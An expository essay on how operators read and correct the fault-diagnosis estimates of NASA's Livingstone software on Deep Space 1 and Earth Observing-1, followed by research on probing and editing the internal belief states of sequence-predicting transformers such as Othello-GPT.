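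Without the policy message, the operators would have to declare the recorder failed. If the recorder was in use at the time, Livingstone would respond as though it had detected the failure itself, and the executive would begin trying to recover a working device. The false diagnosis could also lead to others. For example, operators might declare a heater's switch "stuck off" to keep the heater off. If the heater then came on and drew current, Livingstone would have to explain the current without that switch, and it might diagnose a fault in a working sensor.

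A restriction is also a poor substitute for a correction. If the operators learn that a current sensor is broken, they could declare the camera unusable to keep it out of future plans. But Livingstone would still treat the sensor as working and could misdiagnose the switch, so the operators need to correct the sensor's entry.

The operators can correct an entry only in the terms Livingstone uses. The health message contains a device and a status but cannot include a probability or a reason, so an operator who thinks a valve is 70 per cent likely to be stuck must either declare it stuck or leave the existing diagnosis alone. Operators also cannot enter a known sensor error, such as a reading that is always double the true value.

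Instead of editing individual beliefs, operators of Deep Space 1 could also disable Remote Agent altogether with a single command. The spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could send the same command. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was important in convincing the mission's managers that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

### What happens after an override

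Suppose the current plan runs until noon on Friday, and the executive will request the next one on Thursday evening. Livingstone has declared the camera switch failed, but engineers on the ground have got it working again. Remote Agent won't detect the repair, because under its design only a health update can mark a failed device as working again. The engineers send one on Tuesday. The diagnosis changes, but the current plan doesn't, because the planner wrote it assuming the switch had failed. The camera returns to normal use after noon on Friday, when the next plan starts. If the update arrives just after Thursday evening's request, the camera has to wait for the plan after that.

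Operators who need the camera sooner must force a new plan by sending a further message, EXEC_ABORT_TO_MODE. The executive then abandons the current plan, brings the spacecraft to standby and asks the planner to start again. With Deep Space 1's planner, this would take an hour or more, and any activity in progress under the old plan would be lost. Pell and colleagues left the decision to the operators. For later missions, they suggested software that could determine without operators whether a restored device was worth a new plan.

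The engineers may also be wrong about the switch. Their message changes Livingstone's estimate, but not the hardware, the model or future readings. If the switch is still stuck, the current doesn't drop when the new plan calls for turning the camera off, and Livingstone again infers "switch stuck on". After some failed attempts at recovery, Remote Agent again declares that the switch has failed.

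Pell and colleagues judged that labeling a device healthy too early would waste time and resources but would not have dire consequences. This seems right for a switch that ignores its commands, but it is less reassuring for a device that does damage when the software tries to use it, such as a valve that leaks fuel once it opens.

The same loop can undo an operator's override even when the operator is right. If the switch is working but the current sensor always reads "non-zero", and the operator only declares the switch healthy, the next false reading will lead Livingstone back to "stuck on". The operator also has to set the sensor to "unknown", so that Livingstone can treat the switch as off despite the reading. Because the model lists the switch and the sensor separately, the operator can work out in advance which entries to change.

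If operators wrongly declare a device failed, the planner stops using it, so there may never be a reading that contradicts them. The device then stays out of use until somebody on the ground sends another health update. Operators who distrust a device but have no firm evidence against it would do better to declare it unusable, which leaves the diagnosis open.

### The flight of May 1999

The Remote Agent team originally planned a 12-hour run to build confidence, followed by a six-day run that would test everything. In the six-day scenario, the camera switch would appear to be stuck on. Remote Agent would try repeatedly to turn it off, then give up and make a new plan. The team would then end the simulated fault, and ground operators would use a health update, which was designed for this kind of case, to tell Livingstone that the switch was fixed.

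Neither run took place. In March 1999, the managers of Deep Space 1 decided that Remote Agent should not turn the camera off after each use, because they worried about thermal effects. They also limited thrusting with the ion engine to about 12 hours. The team responded with a two-day scenario in which the camera appeared to be stuck for the entire run, so ground operators no longer had a repair to announce. The 12-hour run was also cancelled, after an unrelated problem with the spacecraft used up much of the time set aside for the experiment.

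The managers did not want Remote Agent to turn the camera off, so the team had it believe, falsely, that the camera's switch was stuck on. Remote Agent could then still photograph asteroids for navigation, which it could not have done if the team had declared the camera unusable. Declaring the camera usable would have left the planner free to turn it off. The false belief was safe because the part that affected the power budget, that the camera was on, was true. As a further precaution, the flight set-up did not issue commands to the camera's switch.

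Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 29 hours from 17 May, until a timing fault in the executive led the team to stop the run. It flew for six more hours on 21 May, following a new scenario that the team had written and tested overnight. JPL lists four simulated failures, and Bernard and colleagues supply some of the detail:

| Date | Simulated failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera used |
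| 21 May | Electronics unit not working | Reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | Faulty sensor | Blamed the sensor and not the device it measured |
| 21 May | Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

The team simulated a failure by feeding false monitor readings to Remote Agent. Pell and colleagues had suggested that the override messages could also inject faults during testing, but an override would have given Livingstone the diagnosis. With false readings, Livingstone had to work out the diagnosis itself, and the executive and planner had to act on it.

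All four diagnoses were correct, which is good evidence that the process from reading to response worked on a real spacecraft. It's much weaker evidence of how often Livingstone would be right in general, because the team chose the failures in advance and made the readings consistent with them. The team had already run about 110 ground tests of Livingstone for each major software release, covering the most likely failures. The flight never required Livingstone to diagnose a failure that its model did not describe.

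### Did anyone correct the estimate in flight?

Bernard and colleagues list "update estimated spacecraft state database from Ground" among the experiment's objectives. Nayak and colleagues describe this objective as demonstrating that ground commands could update Livingstone's state. Bernard and colleagues report that the flight achieved all the objectives, and Rayman (1999) also reported complete success in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* two days after the second run.

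The only health update that either team describes announced that the camera switch was fixed, and it belonged to the six-day scenario. Their accounts of the two flights do not mention a health update. One may have been sent during the first run, since the team wrote the second to cover the remaining 30 per cent of the objectives, and the published contents of that second run are ion thrusting, three failures and two consecutive plans. The team had probably tested the message many times on the ground, where the six-day scenario was one of the two used for testing until March. EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE was not among the flight objectives.

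The flight therefore showed that operators could read the estimate and trace the messages behind it. The evidence that they could also overwrite it, and so change the spacecraft's behaviour, comes mainly from the design and from the statement that the objective was met, not from watching it happen in flight. That evidence is still fairly strong, because anyone who knows the design can follow a changed entry step by step to the next plan.

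The second run did produce an error that the operators might have corrected. While Remote Agent was starting the ion engine, a monitor value was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent, and from then on Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. In their early account, Nayak and colleagues wrote that supporting software had failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and that Remote Agent had correctly stopped its start-up commands. Bernard and colleagues later attributed the problem to the lost value, though nobody established why it was lost. The monitors did not repeat their values periodically, a safeguard that the team had considered unnecessary for an experiment.

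The telemetry included the messages between the monitor and Remote Agent, so the team quickly narrowed the problem down to a message that the monitor had not sent or Remote Agent had not received. Livingstone's model also had named modes for the engine, including standby, start-up and steady thrusting. Under the design in Pell and colleagues' paper, an operator who knew the engine's true state could have entered it with one message, though there is no report that anyone did. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the rest of the scenario with the wrong mode recorded for its engine.

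## Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1 and the errors of an explicit estimate

On Deep Space 1, Livingstone recorded the wrong mode for the engine because it never received a reading. It could also be wrong when every reading arrived, because after each command it kept only a few likely states of the hardware and dropped the rest. Kurien and Nayak showed in *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (2000) that the true state may be one of those dropped, since a failure can look improbable when it happens and not show up in the readings until several commands later.

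### Losing the true history

Kurien and Nayak's example has a pump, two valves, and a driver that relays commands to both valves. Everything starts switched off, with the valves closed. To keep the example simple, the program tracks only one state at a time.

| Command | What happens | The program's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the driver on | The driver fails | The driver is on |
| Open the valves | The valves never receive the command and stay closed | Both valves are open |
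| Turn the pump on | Pressure builds at the pump, but nothing flows past the valves | Both valves have just shut by themselves |

The first two mistakes cause no conflict because there is no flow to measure until the pump runs. By then the program has dropped the state in which the driver failed, so it must explain the missing flow from the state it kept. A pump failure alone can't explain it, because the pump is producing pressure. In that state the valves are already open, and a driver failure at this point wouldn't close them. The only explanation left is that both valves shut independently at the same moment.

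Suppose, for illustration, that each failure has a probability of 1 per cent. The true history involves one failure, but the program's explanation involves two, which have a joint probability of 0.01 per cent. With ten valves, its explanation would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and the program would still have to accept it. If the model didn't allow an open valve to shut by itself, the program would have no explanation.

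Tracking more states makes this kind of error rarer. But Kurien and Nayak point out that whatever fraction of the possible histories a program tracks, someone can construct a case in which the true history is not among them. An operator could easily read the resulting estimate, which lists two failed valves and a working driver, but all three entries are wrong.

### Going back to change an earlier diagnosis

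Kurien and Nayak's remedy was Livingstone 2, or L2. It records the commands and what each component may have done at each step, so the search can revise an earlier choice when the current estimate stops fitting the readings.

L2 uses ranks instead of exact probabilities. Normal behaviour has rank 0, an ordinary failure has rank 1, and rarer failures have higher ranks. The rank of a history is the sum of the ranks of its failures. Each increase of one rank means roughly an order of magnitude less likely. Ranks suit spacecraft because engineers can usually judge which of two failures is more plausible, but rarely know the exact probability of failure for a part that may be the only one of its kind.

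In the valve example, the missing flow produces two conflicts. The driver and the first valve can't both have behaved normally, nor can the driver and the second valve. L2 searches for the lowest-ranked set of failures that includes at least one component from each conflict. The driver alone is enough and has rank 1, while the two valves together have rank 2. L2 therefore diagnoses a driver failure at the first command.

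After each new command, L2 extends the histories it is tracking on the assumption that nothing else has failed, and discards any that contradict the new readings. If at least one survives, it stops. If none does, it raises the permitted rank by one and searches the whole record again. It can therefore reverse a diagnosis that was reasonable at the time. For example, suppose the driver has failed and only the first valve has received a command to open. L2 may first diagnose a stuck valve, if that is the more likely failure. When the second valve also fails to open, L2 replaces that diagnosis with a failed driver.

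A full record would soon become too large. The Deep Space 1 model needed 4,041 propositions and 13,503 clauses for each time step. L2 adds only the variables that a command affects, which took about 40 clauses per step in Kurien and Nayak's tests. It also discards old observations, and in those tests it kept them for a single step. It keeps the conflicts it has already found, so combinations that old observations ruled out stay ruled out. However, if L2 had not checked a history before discarding the observation that contradicts it, it may accept that history later. Kurien and Nayak call these false histories "imposters", and L2 can eliminate them only if later observations contradict them. Discarding observations never causes L2 to rule out a history that fits.

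The tests included a 59-component model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars. After 26 normal steps, a failure in the flow became visible, and L2 found eight histories that explained it in 0.19 seconds. Five steps later, an unrelated failure ruled out all eight. L2 rediagnosed the entire run in 0.08 seconds because it could reuse the conflicts it had stored. But when the flow failure occurred four times in one run, the conflicts all involved the same components. L2 spent 174 seconds generating 2,694 candidates, then 33 seconds ruling out all but eight of them.

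### One candidate or several

According to NASA Ames' 2004 fact sheet *Livingstone on Earth Observing One (EO-1)*, the first version of Livingstone could give operators "only a single candidate", while L2 gave them several. This seems to contradict Williams and Nayak's 1996 paper, in which the search usually ended with two explanations. Kurien and Nayak also describe the first version as tracking some number *n* of likely states.

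The statements are compatible if the fact sheet describes what operators received. On Deep Space 1, the telemetry contained only one current diagnosis for each device. Alternatively, the engineers may have set *n* to one for the flight.

### The Earth Observing-1 experiment

In September 2004, NASA uploaded L2 to Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite launched in 2000 to photograph the Earth. Separate planning software commanded the satellite, while L2 monitored the results and sent its diagnoses to the ground. The planner didn't use these diagnoses, so a wrong one could mislead an operator but not change the satellite's behaviour.

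Hayden, Sweet and Christa describe a model of only 12 components in *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*. Three belonged to the Hyperion imager, seven to the Advanced Land Imager, and two to the recorder that stored the pictures. These components mostly had simple modes such as open and closed. The team left out the attitude control and power systems, whose behaviour is continuous and therefore harder to describe with a short list of modes.

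The team ran 17 test scenarios, two of them without faults. In each of the other 15, they altered the telemetry to simulate one fault, such as an instrument cover that would not open. A diagnosis counted as correct if the simulated fault was among the candidates and every other candidate also fitted the readings, so L2 could pass without identifying the simulated fault as the only candidate. In ground tests on hardware like the satellite's, L2 ended with two candidates for ten of the faults and one candidate for four, and missed the remaining fault.

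Most of the pairs consisted of a failed component and a failed sensor. Operators of Deep Space 1 would have had to work out such an alternative themselves, but EO-1's operators had a telemetry page that listed the candidates with their ranks. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* (Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, 2004) describes a test in which the sensor that should detect a fully open cover stopped working. After the command to open the cover, L2 listed two candidates: a broken sensor and a cover stuck halfway. After a later command to close the cover, a second sensor reported that it had closed fully. A stuck cover could not have closed, so L2 kept only the broken sensor as a candidate.

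This revision was useful but easier than the one in the valve example, because the correct explanation was already on the list. Both scenarios that the EO-1 team cited as evidence of revision were of this kind. The evidence for the harder case, recovering an explanation that had looked too unlikely to track, comes from Kurien and Nayak's tests.

The list of candidates could also be incomplete. When the Land Imager's cover was stuck closed, L2's first candidate was correct. Its second was one of two equally likely double faults. L2 found one on a desktop computer and the other on the slow flight processor. With more computing time it would have listed both.

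Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that 16 of the 17 scenarios succeeded in orbit. The fault that L2 missed on the ground, and that the team had expected it to miss in flight, was a data gate that stayed off when it should have switched on. The software commanded the gate on and then off again before a reading could arrive to show whether it had switched on. When L2 had a reading to check, the gate was off, as it was supposed to be by then.

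L2 also ran for at least 143 days of ordinary operation. No component in its model failed during that time, so the experiment provides no evidence about real faults. It did produce false alarms on two of the runs, both because L2 had received incomplete or late information:

- In an early version, L2 could not see the commands that sent pictures to the ground. When this overlapped with taking new pictures, L2 saw the recorder change mode without any command and diagnosed a fault.
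- Later, the satellite's processor was so busy that a task fell behind. L2 learned that the power to the Land Imager's cover mechanism had come on about a third of a second before it learned of the command to turn it on.

The team had anticipated late readings. Between "closed" and "open", for instance, the model had a temporary mode called "opening", in which L2 would accept any reading. This gave slow readings time to arrive, but it didn't help when the reading came first. The second false alarm came at the end of the longest run, which lasted 55 days, although the report's conclusion describes that run as free of false positives.

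Operators had fewer ways to deal with a wrong diagnosis than on Deep Space 1. L2 could in principle produce the chain of reasoning behind a diagnosis, but the team left that feature out of the flight software, partly to save bandwidth. The ground procedures that Hayden and colleagues list let operators start and stop L2, change its time delays and retrieve its logs, but include no message for correcting a component's mode. After diagnosing a failure, L2 normally kept reporting it until someone shut L2 down, even if the component had recovered. L2's initial estimate was that the satellite was idle, so restarting L2 at any other time would produce a false estimate and more false alarms.

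### Searching for misdiagnoses before flight

Some errors come from the model itself. In L2's models, for example, a working component can change mode only in response to a command. A relief valve opens without one when the pressure gets too high. If engineers modelled the valve in the usual way, L2 would have to diagnose its normal operation as a failure. EO-1's model had no such component, but the model of any spacecraft with a pressurised fuel system might have one.

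Engineers can find some misdiagnoses by simulating many more failures than they could write tests for by hand. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, Lindsey and Pecheur describe Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that runs the actual diagnosis program against a simulated device. The tool issues commands, injects faults, and compares the diagnosis with the simulator's true state after every step. It can also back up to an earlier step and try a different fault.

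The strictest version of the comparison requires L2's most likely candidate to match the true mode of every component. A looser one accepts a match with any candidate on the list. Both produced many irrelevant errors, mainly because a fault in a component that isn't in use may have no visible effect. Lindsey and Pecheur got the most useful results from a third test, which requires only that at least one candidate contain no false faults. If a switch is stuck and a sensor is broken, both "switch stuck" and "nothing has failed" pass this test, so it catches wrong diagnoses but not missed ones.

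They tried it on a 535-component model of the fuel system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle that NASA cancelled before it flew. Thirty scenarios based on the developers' tests produced no violations, but an automatically generated set covering more than 10,000 states produced five. In one, a helium valve stuck open after a command to close. L2 detected a problem, but its first four candidate diagnoses were all a faulty sensor on the valve, differing only in when the sensor had failed. The fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. The list did not include "stuck open", although the model had that mode.

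Lindsey and Pecheur had not found the cause when they wrote. They suggested that the ranks might need adjusting, that L2 might need to search further or return more candidates, or that the program itself might have a bug.

Livingstone PathFinder used a second copy of Livingstone, with the same model, as its simulator. This made the tests easy to set up and good at exposing problems in the search. But if the model described a valve incorrectly, the simulated valve would have the same error, and the diagnosis would appear to be right. Finding such errors requires an independent simulator or the real hardware. Lindsey and Pecheur regarded mistakes in the model as a major source of trouble, so they were considering more realistic simulators.

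### Adding up the histories

The list of candidates for the helium valve shows another weakness of tracking histories. Four of its five entries lead to the same present state, a broken sensor. An operator deciding what to do next cares much more about the total probability that the sensor is broken than about when it broke.

For a state *s* at time *t*, that total is

$$P(s_t = s \mid \text{evidence}) = \sum_{h \text{ ending in } s} P(h \mid \text{evidence})$$

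where each *h* is a complete history. A program that ranks single histories uses only the largest term of the sum, which can put the states in the wrong order. Suppose that a valve has just stuck with probability 0.005, and that a sensor may have broken at any of the last four steps, with probability 0.003 each time. All five histories fit the readings equally well. The most likely single history is the stuck valve. But the four sensor histories add up to 0.012, so the sensor is the more likely culprit, by about 71 per cent to 29.

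Kurien and Nayak deliberately leave this sum out of their ranks. They treat each rank as infinitely less likely than the one below it, so no number of rank-2 histories can outweigh one of rank 1. This is a reasonable simplification when failures differ greatly in probability and the record is short. It gets worse as there are more steps at which a fault could have occurred unnoticed.

Best-first belief state enumeration and best-first belief state update correct this by ranking states by the summed probability of their histories, while still searching for the most likely states first. They only partly solve the problem of lost history, because the sum can include only histories that pass through states the program has kept. If the system is small enough, the program can avoid that problem by keeping every state.

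### A rover's power system

Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues at MIT and JPL took this approach in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, a 2026 study of a simulated rover. They used a program called Mini-ME, which works out all possible combinations of modes in advance. While the rover is running, Mini-ME only has to update their probabilities with Bayes' rule, in the form given in the first section. The model had two hidden variables, the battery's charging rate and the rover's power use. Each had four possible values, giving at most 16 combinations.

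The probabilities also help Mini-ME handle unreliable readings. Gomez and colleagues replaced a random 10 per cent of the readings with incorrect ones. When Mini-ME treated every reading as certain, as Livingstone did, each false reading produced a false diagnosis. When the model included a probability of error, the false readings caused only brief changes in the estimate. However, Mini-ME then needs more evidence before its estimate reflects a real change, so it responds more slowly.

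Gomez and colleagues compared it with two programs they wrote to imitate Livingstone's search. One used unit propagation, the simple inference method used on Deep Space 1, and the other used Z3, a modern program for checking logical consistency. In the test, the rover suddenly began drawing too much power as it drove.

| Method | Computing time (seconds) | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ME, readings treated as certain | 0.0085 | 0.24 |
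| Mini-ME, readings may be wrong | 0.0537 | 0.2 |
| Search with unit propagation | 1.8848 | 1.8 |
| Search with Z3 | 6.6815 | 1.8 |

Even the slower version of Mini-ME was about 35 times faster than the search with unit propagation. But a system with 16 combinations is close to the best case for a method that lists them all. Newmaap, the simulated spacecraft from 1996, had around 10⁴³ combinations, and no computer could store a probability for each. Gomez and colleagues argue that Mini-ME will scale better than search because it does the heavy computation before the mission. This may be true of moderately larger systems, or of a spacecraft that engineers can divide into nearly independent parts, but their experiment doesn't test it.

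One of the estimates is also easy to misread. In a run without faults, the rover began to drive while its charging switch was on. Driving used more power than the charger supplied, so the battery lost charge, and Mini-ME's estimate of the charge rate changed from "nominal" to "not charging". Gomez and colleagues count this as correct, although they define the charge rate as the level of energy coming in, and the charger was still supplying energy. An operator who took "not charging" literally would look for a fault in a working charger.

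## Reading and editing the hidden state of sequence-predicting networks

The rover's "not charging" could mislead an operator who took it literally, but engineers had written down what it meant. Nobody writes such definitions for a neural network. To test whether people can still read a network's estimate, researchers have trained networks on small artificial worlds whose hidden state they can calculate, so they can check every reading against it. The networks in these experiments only predict the next item in a sequence, unlike the control policies in the next section, which act on a world.

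### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the position, but working out the colour of a square requires tracking every flip since its disc was placed.

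In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It was an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, such as C5, and it received no board, rules or colours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 tournament games.

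The random-game version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the tournament version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

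They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. More flexible probes did much better on the trained networks but poorly on the untrained one, which suggests that they were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves.

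To test whether the network used the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions, chose one square in each, and adjusted the activations in small steps to change the probe's output for that square. They compared the network's top predictions before and after the edit with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed.

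In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network used the board, because its training could not have included a game that led to such a position. The predictions also changed to the right moves, which would be very unlikely if the edit had only damaged the network.

However, editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 in one layer, and the next layer changed it back. The edit had altered only the activations for the latest move, so later layers could still use unedited information about earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, and editing five in a row worked best. Livingstone could also undo an operator's override, but the operator could tell from its model which other entry to change.

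### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player, instead of black or white. In the version trained on random games, the probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent with the colours. Earlier linear probes had failed because they used the colours, and their failure had seemed to mean that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

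To see why the labels matter so much, suppose one number in the network is +1 if a square holds the current player's disc, −1 if it holds the opponent's, and 0 if it is empty. Then +1 means black on odd-numbered moves, when Black is the current player, and white on even-numbered moves. A linear probe for "black" must give this number a fixed weight, and whether that weight is positive or negative, its sign will be wrong on half the moves. A probe with a hidden layer can avoid this by combining the number with whose turn it is.

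The linear probe's 75 per cent accuracy is also roughly what a probe would get by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest, since slightly more than half of the squares in the data were empty.

The same thing could happen with the camera switch on Deep Space 1. A network monitoring the switch might represent whether its state matched its last command, rather than whether it was on. A linear probe for "on" would then do badly even though the network had all the information the operator wanted, because a switch that matches its last command can be on or off. The operator would have to think of probing for the match, or use a more flexible probe and accept a greater risk that the probe had computed the answer itself.

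Editing also became much simpler with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues used the kind of edit described in the first section, adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square to the activations at each layer. The predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors after a disc's owner was changed and 0.02 after a disc was removed.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represented which discs the latest move had flipped, a set of labels that an operator might not have thought to try. When they erased this information for one disc, the predictions mostly changed to match a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions had 0.486 errors on average, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

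The network probably didn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, increasingly so towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network may use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. But their edits still worked in endgames, leaving 0.112 errors, so the board still affected the network's moves. An operator may therefore find an estimate that affects behaviour but isn't the only thing that determines it.

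Later work supports the Othello result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method linked the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and that the features were very similar across models. A vocabulary that works for one network may therefore be a good starting point for another.

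*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why linear probes work so often. The parts of a transformer that carry information between positions and produce the output read activations through linear maps, and the paper proves that any feature read in this way must lie along the same directions in every context. When a small transformer was given a nonlinear output stage instead, it reached about 95 per cent accuracy on an arithmetic task, while a linear probe reached only about 20 per cent. But the proof applies only to features that a linear part of the network can read, and "black", or any other label an operator chooses, may not be one of them.

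### A probability for every state

The moves in an Othello game leave no uncertainty about the board, so Othello-GPT can't show whether a network represents degrees of belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and emits a visible symbol at each step. It is like the partially observable Markov decision process in the first section, without the actions.

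Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 85 per cent, and each of the other letters with probability 7.5 per cent. A component with three modes and an unreliable sensor would behave similarly.

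An observer who knows these probabilities can use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief state after any sequence:

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Because the three probabilities add up to one, each row corresponds to a point in a triangle, known as a simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The distance from a point to the side opposite a corner gives the probability of that corner's state. The beliefs for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A network that kept only the most likely state would produce three clusters instead.

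Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without telling it about the hidden states. They then used linear regression to look for the correct belief *b* in the network's activations *a*:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The matrix *W* and the constant vector *c* minimize the squared error. The activations came from the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In this network it had 64 numbers, which *W* turned into three probabilities.

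The resulting points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, equivalent to an error of roughly two percentage points. The pattern developed gradually during training. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

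In Mess3, however, the probabilities of the next letter determine the whole belief state, so the regression might have recovered only the network's next prediction. To distinguish the belief state from the next prediction, Shai and colleagues used a second process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts further ahead.

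Here they compared the distances between beliefs in the network with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-bit forecasts, the R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that was unnecessary for its next prediction but might be useful later. No single layer contained the full belief, so the regression worked only on the activations of all layers together.

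This is the closest counterpart in a learned network to the formal belief state, because it gives a probability for every hidden state and Bayes' rule gives the correct values after each symbol. Ordinary probes also output probabilities, but those may reflect uncertainty in decoding the network. In this experiment, the target was the probabilities themselves. An operator who could read them after "A, B" would see that state 2 was the most likely but that state 1 was still a serious possibility.

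Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs, and they acknowledge that they had not tested whether the network used them for Bayesian updates. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't inevitable. Their processes had at most five hidden states. For a realistic board game, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store the beliefs only in compressed form.

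### From small networks to open language models

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, while a transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which also uses Mess3, finds that the transformer's intermediate representations are a distorted version of the correct beliefs, and derives the distortion from the way the transformer combines earlier symbols. An operator may therefore read different estimates at different layers, even if the final estimate is accurate.

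*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the method to two processes that respond to each other's output. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each process, with an R² of at least 0.992. Separate beliefs are useful because a reader can inspect one at a time, as Livingstone's operators could look up one component without reading the probability of every combination of modes.

Researchers tested these networks on the same processes they had trained them on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six existing open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each one sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. With their weights fixed, the language models had to infer the process from the sequence itself.

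Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. R² was extremely low for randomly matched beliefs.

The activations often contained more information than the output showed. Qwen3.5-9B's output was typically about as accurate as a forecast based on only the last three to five letters. A separate readout that Balcells and colleagues trained on the activations usually made better predictions than the model did, so judging the model's estimate by its output alone would have underrated it.

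They also tested whether the models used the beliefs by editing the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Two methods of editing left predictions about as accurate as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them substantially worse. The predictions therefore depended on this part of the activations, a dependence that Shai and colleagues had not shown for their own network.

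This is a large step from a four-layer network, but the result has limits. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model. They also trained a new probe for each sequence, using beliefs calculated from the true process. Such a probe can't be trained for an unfamiliar process, and an operator who could calculate the beliefs directly would have little need for it.

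### Good directions from an incoherent map

A probe may recover the correct state from a network whose behaviour doesn't fit that state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests that use only the network's predictions. They argue that a test of whether the next prediction is legal can be far too easy to pass. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picked columns at random would almost always name a legal move without any information about the board.

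The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The transformers learned from lists that gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". Some lists followed the shortest route, some followed routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and others were random walks.

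Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The driver's situation is the same after either route, so the network should accept the same continuations. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network accepted all of them after the other, counting a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent.

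A second test, for distinction, compares two different situations. Some continuations are legal in one but not the other, and the network should treat these continuations differently in the two situations. The last column of this table gives the proportion for which it did.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
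| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The compression test is strict, because a single disagreement in 30 samples counts as failure, even if the turn's probability is just above 1 per cent after one route and just below it after the other. But the network trained on shortest routes also navigated poorly after detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a random 1 per cent of its turns with other legal ones, it completed a valid journey 69 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, the figure fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 per cent of its journeys with half of its turns replaced.

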